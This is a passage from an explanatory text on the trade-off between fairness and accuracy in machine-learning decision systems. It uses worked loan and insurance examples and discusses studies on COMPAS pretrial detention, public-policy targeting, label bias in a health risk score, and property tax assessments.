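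Much of this loss comes from the cap of 120 loans. A lender that can lend more could keep all 80 loans in A and approve 40 of B's low scorers. This would equalise the approval rates, and 148 decisions would still be correct.

The loss also depends on how much a mistake costs. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, its profit, measured in repaid loans, is 108 − 4 × 12 = 60 with the single cut-off and 98 − 4 × 22 = 10 with 60 loans in each group. The lender's cheapest way to equalise the approval rates is to refuse 40 of A's high scorers, which leaves a profit of 40 but gives nobody in B an additional loan.

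### What the size of the loss depends on

Refusing an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying cuts the lender's chance of being right from 90% to 10%, a loss of 0.8 right decisions. Approving one with a 40% chance cuts it from 60% to 40%, a loss of 0.2. Twenty of each make up the 20 right decisions that the lender lost. In general, a constraint adds

Σ |2*p* − 1|

mistakes, summed over everyone whose decision changes. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, prove a version of this formula that allows for unequal costs. The loss is small if few decisions change, or if the ones that change were close calls anyway.

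Small corrections therefore reduce accuracy only slightly. If applicants' scores are spread evenly around the cut-off, moving it by a distance *s* changes a number of decisions proportional to *s*, and the average loss per changed decision is also proportional to *s*. The total loss then grows with *s*², so a lender that moves its cut-offs half as far loses a quarter as much accuracy. Menon and Williamson prove that, for any distribution of scores, each further step towards equality reduces accuracy by at least as much as the step before when fairness is measured as the difference between the groups' approval rates. They caution that the proof doesn't cover ratios of approval rates, such as the one used in the four-fifths rule.

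How many decisions have to change depends on how closely the outcome and the group are aligned in the data. Under a demographic parity constraint, Menon and Williamson find that the best rule is to approve an applicant if

*p* − *c* − λ(*g* − *k*) > 0,

where *g* is the probability, judging from the inputs, that the applicant belongs to the favoured group, *k* is a fixed reference level and λ sets the strength of the correction. If the inputs reveal the group exactly, this comes down to one cut-off per group. If they reveal almost nothing about it, *g* is nearly the same for everyone, and the model's decisions hardly differ between the groups in the first place. The correction does most damage when the people who are likely to repay are also the people who are likely to belong to the favoured group, because it then works directly against the prediction.

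A fairness constraint can affect accuracy more when the outcome depends mainly on an input that carries information about a person's group. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) reports a simulation with three yes-or-no inputs, two of which carried such information. Lin and Booth trained logistic regression on the simulated data with an increasingly heavy fairness penalty. As the penalty grew, the error rate ranged from about 10% to about 30% when the outcome depended mainly on one of those two inputs, but stayed between about 18% and 25% when it depended mainly on the third.

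For demographic parity there is also a limit that no method can beat. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if two groups receive the favourable decision at equal rates, then

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |base rate in A − base rate in B|.

If 80% of a group would repay but the lender approves only 70%, it must wrongly refuse at least 10% of the group. A group's error rate is therefore at least the gap between its approval rate and its base rate, the share who would repay. If two groups have base rates of 80% and 60% and the lender approves the same share of each, their error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. A lender with perfect foresight could reach this limit by approving 70% of each group, wrongly refusing 10% of the first and wrongly approving 10% of the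 second.

The bound sets a minimum for the total error, but it is a poor guide to how much of that error the constraint caused. The lender in the example had error rates of 16% and 28% before any constraint, a total of 44%. With 60 loans in each group, both rates are 32%, a total of 64%. If the base rates are equal, the minimum is zero, but the constraint can still make decisions worse. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulate two groups with the same average risk, one of which has more high-risk people. The best rule, a single cut-off, detains more of that group, so equalising the detention rates would mean departing from that rule.

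Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that accuracy and similar outcomes unavoidably conflict wherever groups really differ. They criticise Cooper and Abrams, among others, for treating this conflict as a product of how researchers frame the problem. They also argue that machine learning is least useful where the gaps between groups are largest, since a quota could do the same job. Zhao and Gordon's bound supports the claim of an unavoidable conflict when the criterion is demographic parity and the model is very accurate. The claim does not hold for every fairness criterion, because a perfect model satisfies equalised odds however different the base rates are.

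### When equal opportunity leaves nothing to predict

Equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, is a milder demand than equalised odds. With an imperfect model, however, it can cancel out everything the model has learned. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, give an example with two groups and one yes-or-no input. Here it is with 160 loan applicants, where the input is whether the applicant has a weak or a strong credit file:

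| | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Group C, weak file | 60 | 27 (45%) |
| Group C, strong file | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| Group D, weak file | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Group D, strong file | 40 | 32 (80%) |

The most accurate rule refuses only the weak files in C. It is right in 110 of 160 cases, or 68.75%. But it approves every repayer in D and only 15 of the 42 in C.

To equalise the two rates, the lender can approve more people in C or refuse some in D. Approving someone with a weak file in C reduces the expected number of right decisions by 0.1, while refusing anyone in D reduces it by at least 0.5. The lender therefore loses the least accuracy by approving everyone in C. It then approves all 160 applicants, which it could do without reading their files, and is right 104 times, or 65%.

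The loss is less than four points because the model was never much better than approving everybody. In another example from the same paper, accuracy falls by about six points, from 86.5% to 80.6%. Pinzón and colleagues prove that data like these exist for any input that can take at least two values, but this doesn't show how often such cases occur. They cannot occur if the inputs fully determine the outcome.

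### Pretrial detention in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated the loss from fairness constraints using COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida. Their sample consisted of 3,377 Black and white defendants. Each had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years out of custody without such an arrest.

A new risk model trained on everything in the records except race ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS. It scored a randomly chosen reoffender higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve the model.

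The researchers compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS classified as medium or high risk. A rule with a single cut-off for all defendants would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers then looked for the safest cut-offs for each group under each of three constraints, and repeated the search on 100 random splits of the data.

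| Constraint | Low-risk people among those detained | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

A "low-risk" defendant here is one whom the single cut-off would have released. Because the number of detainees is fixed, detaining a low-risk defendant means releasing a higher-risk one. Under equal detention rates, about 5 in every 100 defendants are jailed instead of released, and another 5 are released instead of jailed.

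These estimates depend on accurate labels. If the arrest records contain label bias, the single cut-off is not the safest rule and part of the estimated rise in crime is not real. The calculation also treats all violent crimes as equally serious and, as the researchers point out, leaves out the long-term effects of detention.

### Public programmes with few places

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) found almost no loss of accuracy from fairness constraints in four public-policy projects. Each project involved a programme that could help only a limited number of people and used a model to choose them.

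| Project | Whom the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Buildings likely to have serious safety violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School dropout prevention, San Salvador | 10,000 of about 300,000 students | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
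| Classroom crowdfunding, United States | 1,000 requests likely to go unfunded | Richer and poorer schools |

The first three were projects with government agencies. The researchers designed the fourth themselves around public data from the charity DonorsChoose, so that others could repeat the analysis.

The researchers measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome. They used equal opportunity as the fairness criterion, reasoning that people who need help should have the same chance of getting it whatever their group. Before any adjustment, the true positive rate in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for everyone else, and the disparity among students reached 250%.

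The researchers then set separate cut-offs for each group using one period's data and tested them on a later period. This largely removed the disparities. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four projects, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Some projects had only a few test periods, so a small loss is still possible, and the theory predicts one.

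Part of the contrast with Broward County probably comes from the share of people each system selects. The San Salvador model selects about 3% of students, whereas the rules for Broward County detain 30% of defendants. Suppose the lender in the loan example can make only 80 loans. It can give 40 to each group, all to high scorers, and lose nothing. At 120 loans, it runs out of high scorers in B, and an equal split means fewer loans are repaid than without the constraint. Rodolfa and colleagues offer a similar explanation. When places are scarce, the cut-off is high, and many people just below it need help as much as those just above it, so swapping them does little harm.

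They present this as a hypothesis. When they varied the number of places in the Kansas project, precision was about the same with and without the adjustment for every number they tried. They also expect larger losses where a model predicts much worse for one group than for another.

The two studies also report their results in different units, which makes them look further apart than they are. When the lender moves to 60 loans in each group, its precision falls from 90% to 82%, which means 83% more defaults. As a rough conversion of the Broward figures, if 10% of released defendants would commit a violent crime under the single cut-off, a 9% rise would add 0.9 percentage points to that rate, and precision among the detainees would fall by about two points. That is still more than Rodolfa and colleagues found, but not by much.

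The size of the loss also depends on the fairness criterion. Equal opportunity lets a group with more need receive more places, while equal detention rates ignore differences in risk. In the loan example with 120 loans, equal opportunity reduces the number of repaid loans by about 8 and demographic parity reduces it by 10. In Broward County, the estimated rise in violent crime was 4% instead of 9% when the rule could consider prior convictions.

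### Measurements from 2026

Lin and Booth tested their penalised logistic regression on COMPAS data. The gap in this table is the difference between the groups' true positive rates or between their false positive rates, whichever is larger.

| Method | Accuracy | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 68.1% | 24.2 points |
| Constraint based on recorded race | 67.4% | 15.4 points |
| Lin and Booth's penalty, based on estimated race | 67.8% | 13.0 points |
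| Deleting the inputs related to race | 59.5% | 20.5 points |

The penalty nearly halved the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, less than the variation between random splits. Deleting the inputs related to race lowered accuracy by more than eight points and barely narrowed the gap, so a large loss of accuracy can result from the method rather than the fairness goal.

The method estimates each person's group from other columns instead of using recorded race, and on COMPAS its estimates are only somewhat better than chance. Lin and Booth warn that errors in these estimates may limit how well the method protects the real groups. On the Adult dataset, the penalty cut the gap from 4.6 points to 2.5, while accuracy fell from 85.6% to 83.7%. Accuracy there varied by about four points between splits, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

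*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) describes a much broader test. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables. Given some labelled rows from a new table, it predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training. Kenfack and colleagues built a version called FairTFM, which uses adversarial training, much as Zhang and colleagues did, to keep information about a column marked as sensitive out of the model's internal calculations.

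They tested it on 120 tasks from a US census survey, which combine five questions, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with three characteristics (gender, age and race) and eight states. The table shows averages over all the tasks. TabPFNv2.5 is a leading foundation model with no fairness component, and XGBoost is a widely used decision-tree method.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
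|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 points | 9.8 points |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 points | 9.7 points |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 points | 9.4 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 points | 6.5 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 points | 5.1 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 points | 2.5 points |

FairTFM is between 4.1 and 8.2 percentage points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5. With the lightest fairness penalty, it is only 1.5 points behind XGBoost, which the researchers ran at its default settings. Both gaps reflect FairTFM's small, simple network as well as its fairness constraint.

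A better comparison is with the same small network, trained the same way but without the fairness components. On ten of the tasks, FairTFM with λ = 0.7 had very similar accuracy to that network and smaller gaps. With λ = 25, FairTFM was clearly less accurate.

Later increases in λ also sacrificed more accuracy for each point of improvement in demographic parity, as expected from Menon and Williamson's result. Raising λ from 0.7 to 10 lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and narrowed the demographic parity gap by 1.4 points. Raising it from 10 to 25 lowered accuracy by another 2.3 points and narrowed that gap by only 0.4 points, although the equal opportunity gap halved.

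A fairness constraint can make a model worse in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. On 12 further tasks, Kenfack and colleagues combined XGBoost with the game-based training method of Agarwal and colleagues and measured how well the resulting model ranked people. The chance that a randomly chosen positive case outranked a randomly chosen negative one fell from about 80% to about 70%. The method picks a classifier at random for each decision, so its output ranks people poorly. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would notice the difference, though one that only approves or rejects applications might not.

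### Equally accurate models with different gaps

In the table above, logistic regression and FairTFM with λ = 0.7 are almost equally accurate, but their demographic parity gaps are 10.7 and 7.7 points. This is possible because accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes, regardless of whom they affect.

Suppose the lender in the loan example trains a second model on different inputs, such as records of rent payments, with these results:

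| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions in A and B | 84 and 72 | 84 and 72 |
| Loans in A and B | 80 and 40 | 76 and 52 |
| Repayers approved in A and B | 72 of 80 and 36 of 60 | 70 of 80 and 42 of 60 |
| Defaults | 12 | 16 |

Both models make 156 correct predictions, but the second narrows the gap in approval rates from 40 points to 24 and the gap in true positive rates from 30 points to 17.5.

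This is consistent with the proof that a single cut-off is best, because that proof assumes fixed inputs and scores that equal the true probabilities. A real developer chooses the inputs, estimates the probabilities from limited records, and usually finds many formulas that fit about equally well. These formulas can disagree about individual applicants, particularly near the cut-off. A developer who looked only for accuracy had no reason to pick the formula with the smallest gap, and may be able to narrow the gap without losing accuracy.

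In US discrimination law, such a model may count as a "less discriminatory alternative". *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the term strictly. The alternative must be at least as accurate for each of the two groups and at least as fair, and better on at least one of these counts. The second model qualifies if accuracy is measured by the number of right decisions. It would not satisfy the lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, because that lender's profit would fall from 60 to 48. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends on who chooses the measure, and on whether a small loss is acceptable in return for a much smaller gap, which the strict definition does not allow.

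The same paper proposes a statistical test of whether an alternative exists. The test assumes that none does, meaning that the current model is already on the frontier, where any improvement for one group or in fairness makes something else worse. It rejects this assumption if the data contradict it strongly enough. A failure to reject is weaker evidence, because the sample may be too small to reveal a better model.

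Choosing among existing models will not always be enough. Rodolfa and colleagues trained many models for the Kansas project, using several model types and many different settings. Every one had a substantial gap between white and non-white people until the researchers adjusted the cut-offs.

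## When does overriding the data make a model more accurate?

Researchers usually estimate how much accuracy a model loses under a fairness constraint by comparing its decisions with the recorded outcomes. If the records contain label bias, meaning errors that differ between groups, measured accuracy can fall even though the constraint has led to more correct decisions.

Suppose a clerk in the loan example recorded some of group B's repaid loans as defaults. According to the records, 24 of B's 60 low scorers repaid and 36 defaulted, but 21 of those 36 had repaid. The true repayment rate among B's low scorers is then 45 out of 60 (75%), and B's true base rate is 81%, almost the same as A's.

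The lender approves only high scorers, 80 people in A and 40 in B. To approve 80% of B as well, it adds 40 of B's low scorers, chosen at random.

| | High scorers only | 80% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions in A | 84 | 84 |
| Right decisions in B, by the records | 72 | 64 |
| Right decisions in B, in truth | 51 | 71 |
| Measured accuracy | 78% | 74% |
| True accuracy | 67.5% | 77.5% |

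According to the records, only 16 of the 40 extra borrowers repay, so the lender appears to have replaced 24 correct refusals with 16 correct approvals. Actually, 30 of them repay, so the lender makes 30 correct decisions about this group instead of 10, a gain of 20. Testing the model on held-back records would not reveal this gain.

The override helps only because the clerk made so many mistakes. Approving B's low scorers raises true accuracy only if more than half of them repay, which requires more than six of the 36 recorded defaults to be wrong. With fewer errors than that, the override lowers true accuracy too. Correcting the records is a better remedy than demographic parity, because the lender would then approve everyone in B and be right 82.5% of the time.

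### A health score that predicted cost

The best-known real case comes from US health care. Hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial risk scores to find these patients. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores.

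Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial score works. This team had the score's inputs, its predictions and the label the developer trained it on. They also had the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

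The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney disease among Black patients at a given score. The score did not use race as an input.

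The cause was the label the developer had trained the score to predict, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year. The score predicted those costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

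Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race, to see what a different label would do. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% by predicted cost and 26.7% of the top 3% by predicted chronic conditions. The fairer chronic-conditions model did worse by the developer's original measure, because the patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those the cost model selected.

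The study also reports a much larger rise in the share of Black patients, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation rather than a new label. The researchers replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which a real model would have to predict.

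Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected from random enrolment among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the same number of patients based on predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

Later work found that a hospital could select patients better even without changing the label. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used data released by Obermeyer's team that imitates the original records to protect patients' privacy. They trained one model to predict cost from all 150 inputs, and another to predict it from only the 128 that described current health, without past spending or demographics. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year,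 however many patients the programme could take, and it selected more Black patients.

More inputs normally help a model, or at least do no harm, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this can fail when the label is biased. An input makes predictions worse if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is linked to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. In their example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably offended less, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. If where people live has little effect on how much they offend, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests that uses neighbourhood as an input will therefore give that person the higher risk score, even though they are less likely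 to offend.

### When a constraint can undo the bias

Obermeyer and colleagues could switch to a better label because the hospital had one. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can sometimes lead to the right model when nobody has a better label or knows how large the bias is.

In a simple example, half of the 200 applicants in group E and half of the 100 in group F have strong credit files. In both groups, 80% of applicants with strong files repay, compared with 20% of those with weak files, so the best rule is to approve the strong files. But the records wrongly list half of F's repayers as defaulters.

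| | E, strong | E, weak | F, strong | F, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Repay in truth | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Repay by the records | 80 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

A model trained on these records refuses everyone in F, because even applicants with strong files seem to default more often than not. Its decisions match the records 78% of the time but are actually correct 70% of the time.

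If the model must satisfy equal opportunity, checked on the same faulty records, it can't refuse every repayer in F without also refusing every repayer in E, which would lower accuracy far too much. The most accurate remaining rule is to approve the strong files in both groups, which gives each group a recorded true positive rate of 80%. Measured accuracy falls to 75%, while true accuracy rises to 80%, the best possible.

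This works because the errors are random among F's repayers. The records miss half of the repayers with strong files and half of those with weak ones, so the share of repayers with strong files stays the same. The method works less well in the loan example, where the clerk made mistakes only about low scorers. When equal opportunity is measured on the clerk's records, B's real true positive rate is 86%, compared with 90% for A. True accuracy rises to about 79%, below the 82.5% that correct records would allow.

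Blum and Stangl also assume that the larger group's records are correct and that there is unlimited data. The best rule must approve the same share of each group and make random errors at the same rate in both, which implies equal base rates. Finally, the larger group has to be big enough to hold the model in place. With label bias alone, the condition is

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

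where *r* is the smaller group's share of the population, η is the error rate of the best rule and ν is the share of the smaller group's positive cases that the records show as negative. In the example the left side is about 0.33. If it were negative, refusing everybody would have the fewest recorded errors. When the smaller group makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the condition holds for any ν below 1.

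The right constraint depends on how the records are wrong. Equalised odds would rule out the right answer in this example, because approving the strong files produces a recorded false positive rate of 20% in E and 40% in F, where many of the recorded defaulters are mislabelled repayers. Demographic parity would be the wrong constraint if F's repayers were missing from the records instead of mislabelled. The people left in F's records would then have weaker files on average, and approving equal shares of the two groups would mean approving too many of them.

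Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax some of these assumptions. They allow the best rule to be wrong more often about some applicants than others, up to a fixed limit. They also prove a result that holds for any data distribution, but it still requires the most accurate model to be fair to begin with.

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan studied the question with simulations, in which the true labels are known. In one set of tests, they treated the reoffending recorded in the COMPAS data as the truth and added errors to the labels. They trained several models, some with methods that push towards demographic parity, and scored them with F1, a measure that combines precision and the true positive rate.

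The results depended on whether the two groups reoffended at the same rate. On a sample where they did, the fairer models did better than ordinary training on the true labels, and their lead grew as label errors became more common. On the biased labels, the same models sometimes did worse. When the researchers left the groups' different reoffending rates in place, enforcing fairness lowered the score on the true labels too when label errors were few, and raised it only when there were enough of them.

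Wick and colleagues also simulated selection bias, in which the training sample contains too few positive cases from one group. Reweighing and a fairness penalty calculated on the training sample both overcorrected, which disadvantaged the other group. A penalty calculated on a separate sample without labels avoided this, since checking demographic parity doesn't require knowing the outcomes. But that sample has to be free of selection bias. One of the reviewers of *Unlocking Fairness* (NeurIPS 2019) called this a critical limitation and noted that it is not obvious how to collect such data.

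### When the labels are right but the inputs are poor

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume instead that the labels are correct. In their model, the inputs describe one group less clearly, so its positive and negative cases are harder to tell apart.

They give an example in which an advantaged and a disadvantaged group take an exam. Unqualified people score 0 on average in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, while qualified people average 4 in both. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 among both qualified and unqualified people in each group. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. These cut-offs miss 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group.

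Lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2 makes the exam miss the same share of qualified people in both groups. But it also lets through 15.9% of unqualified people in the disadvantaged group instead of 6.7%, and raises that group's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. If the exam were ideal, and unqualified people in that group also scored 0 on average, a cut-off of 2 would be both fair and the most accurate.

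Dutta and colleagues prove that such ideal data exist for every dataset of the kind they consider, so their existence cannot be evidence that a particular dataset is biased. Several sets of ideal data may also fit the same records, so the researchers suggest choosing the one closest to the real data. Lowering the cut-off here leads to fewer correct decisions about real people unless someone improves the exam, whereas the constraint in Blum and Stangl's model leads to more.

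They recommend improving the exam. They prove that a new input makes a group's cases easier to separate if, and only if, it carries information about the outcome that the existing inputs lack. For example, an employer could interview applicants instead of rejecting them based on their CVs alone.

### Property taxes

A study of US property taxes offers large-scale evidence that better information can improve both accuracy and fairness. Most US counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated market value. Assessors know less about a house than its buyer does, so their estimates end up too close to the local average. As a result, owners of cheap homes tend to pay too much and owners of expensive homes too little.

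| | Sale price | Rough assessment | Better assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap home | $100,000 | $140,000 | $120,000 |
| Expensive home | $500,000 | $460,000 | $480,000 |
| Average percentage error | | 24% | 12% |
| Price-related differential | | 1.16 | 1.08 |

The last row of this invented example shows a common measure of fairness in property taxation. It is the average ratio of assessment to price, divided by the ratio of the average assessment to the average price. A proportional tax scores 1, and by convention a tax that scores above 1.03 is regressive, meaning it falls too heavily on cheap homes. Moving each assessment closer to its home's sale price reduces both the error and the unfairness.

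In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in practice. They used 26 million sales of single-family homes between 2018 and 2023, from 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. By one measure, 98% of counties had regressive assessments, and counties with more accurate assessments tended to have fairer ones.

The researchers then built two valuation models for each of 2,059 counties, training them on earlier sales and testing them on the most recent year. One model used three features of each house, such as its size and age, and the other used every available feature. Using every feature changed both accuracy and fairness by a statistically significant amount in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.

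A further test started from the counties' existing assessments and added census data on each neighbourhood, such as income, age and education, but not race. It covered 1,619 counties in states that do not cap annual increases in assessments. In most counties the census data made no clear difference, but in 238 both measures changed significantly, and in 229 of those both improved. On average, assessments fell in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

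The study does not show that a model can override a pattern without losing accuracy, because its models gained information and had no fairness constraint. Its definition of fairness also favours the result, since it treats assessments that exactly match sale prices as perfectly fair, while a perfectly accurate model can still violate demographic parity. Even so, greater accuracy can reduce fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appeal their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but they mostly lower the taxes on expensive homes.

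The label may be biased here too, with sale prices understating what homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods would be worth without discrimination. Smith and colleagues cite research that found appraisals in these neighbourhoods as much as 23% below those of comparable homes elsewhere. They argue that moving assessments closer to sale prices would still help, because owners in these neighbourhoods currently pay too much tax even relative to those prices.

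### Is the trade-off a myth?

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that "there can be no general tradeoff between fairness and accuracy". An employer wants to know who will be a good employee, but a hiring model predicts something else, such as how closely an applicant resembles the current staff. Accuracy measures how well the model predicts the outcome somebody chose for it. If that outcome is biased, a fairness constraint can bring decisions closer to what the employer wants. Cooper and Abrams make a similar objection, describing accuracy as mere agreement with the labels.

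Obermeyer's study supports this argument. Changing the health score would have made it less accurate at predicting costs, but the programme was meant for people who were ill, so accuracy at predicting illness mattered more.

Cofone also argues, less convincingly, that fairness cannot conflict with accuracy under definitions such as equalised odds, because these definitions are about error rates. However, groups can have equal error rates that are still high. In the original loan example, where the labels are correct, equalised odds reduces the number of right decisions from 156 to about 138.

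The main reply to the myth argument is that some differences between groups are real and correctly recorded, such as the gap in late payments on US credit files. When the labels are sound, the losses that Corbett-Davies and colleagues, among others, calculate are real. Wick and colleagues accept this and say that their conclusions do not apply where the groups differ. Cofone also allows for it by proposing a test for situations in which a trade-off may occur. The two sides therefore disagree more about how often the records are wrong than about the mathematics.

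### What the records cannot show

The training data cannot settle that disagreement. In the loan example, the lender's table would be the same whether the clerk was careful or mislabelled 21 borrowers.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests to study whether a risk model should consider if someone was arrested in a heavily policed area. The records showed who was arrested again but not who reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. Leaving the area out made the model more accurate if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. Including it made the model more accurate if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest records were consistent with either assumption, so they could not establish which model was more accurate.

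To test whether the override would raise true accuracy, the lender could take a random sample of B's low scorers with recorded defaults and check those records against bank statements. The override raises true accuracy if more than one in six of these records is wrong. In the example more than half are, so checking about 20 would probably be enough. The lender should also check A's records, which may contain mistakes too.

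A small sample may also be enough to choose between labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisited the health-cost problem using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. The researchers report that this was enough to identify the least biased of three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The method still requires records of the better label for those patients.

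True labels hardly exist for crime, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point to studies that measured behaviour without relying on the police. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that the police concentrated on certain places, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another team estimated speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after allowing for how much people sped.

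Outside measures can also be biased. Obermeyer and colleagues counted only chronic conditions that a doctor had diagnosed. Patients who have trouble getting care may have undiagnosed illnesses, so a model trained on diagnoses could still underestimate their needs.

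## What happens when a model may not use race or sex?

The hospital score in the last section underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though race was not one of its inputs. Leaving out a protected characteristic is still the most familiar override, and some laws require it. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask about or consider an applicant's race, as Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024) note in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*.

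*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) sorts fairness rules into two families. Some limit the gaps that decisions produce between groups, while others limit how far a characteristic such as race or sex can itself affect a decision. Deleting the characteristic from a model's inputs follows the second idea, and it may leave the gap unchanged. In the loan example, 90% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers repay in both groups, so once a lender knows an applicant's score, knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction. Deleting the group column therefore changes no predictions, and the lender still approves 80% of A and 40% of B.

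### What the remaining inputs take over

Deletion changes predictions only when the characteristic carries information that the other inputs lack. For a person with the remaining inputs *x*, the best prediction is then an average of what the model would have predicted for each group:

prediction(*x*) = P(A | *x*) × prediction for A + P(B | *x*) × prediction for B,

where P(A | *x*) is the share of people with those inputs who belong to A.

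In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats. European insurers could no longer do so in new contracts from 21 December 2012.

Suppose young men cost a car insurer €900 a year in claims and young women cost it €500 (the figures are invented), and that it insures equal numbers of each. If it may not use sex and knows nothing else about its customers, it has to charge everyone the average of €700. Now suppose it also knows each car's engine size. Half the cars are powerful and half are small. Men drive 80% of the powerful cars and 20% of the small ones, and engine size itself has no effect on claims.

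| Driver | Premium using sex | No sex, no engine size | No sex, but engine size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, powerful car | €900 | €700 | €820 |
| Man, small car | €900 | €700 | €580 |
| Woman, powerful car | €500 | €700 | €820 |
| Woman, small car | €500 | €700 | €580 |

In the last column, the average man pays €772 and the average woman €628, so using engine size restores €144 of the original €400 gap. Women with powerful cars do worst, since they now pay €320 more than they cost.

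Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Let *b* be an input's coefficient in a linear model that includes the group, and *c* the coefficient of the group itself. Let *m* be the amount by which the share of that group rises when the input rises by one unit. After deletion and retraining, the input's coefficient becomes

*b* + *c* × *m*.

Here *b* is zero, *c* is €400 and *m* is 0.6, which gives the €240 difference between powerful and small cars. (With several inputs, *m* is the input's coefficient in a linear model that predicts the group from all of them.) A proxy that identified men perfectly would restore the full €400, and an input unrelated to sex would restore none of it. This can happen without anyone at the insurer intending it, because training sets the new coefficient automatically.

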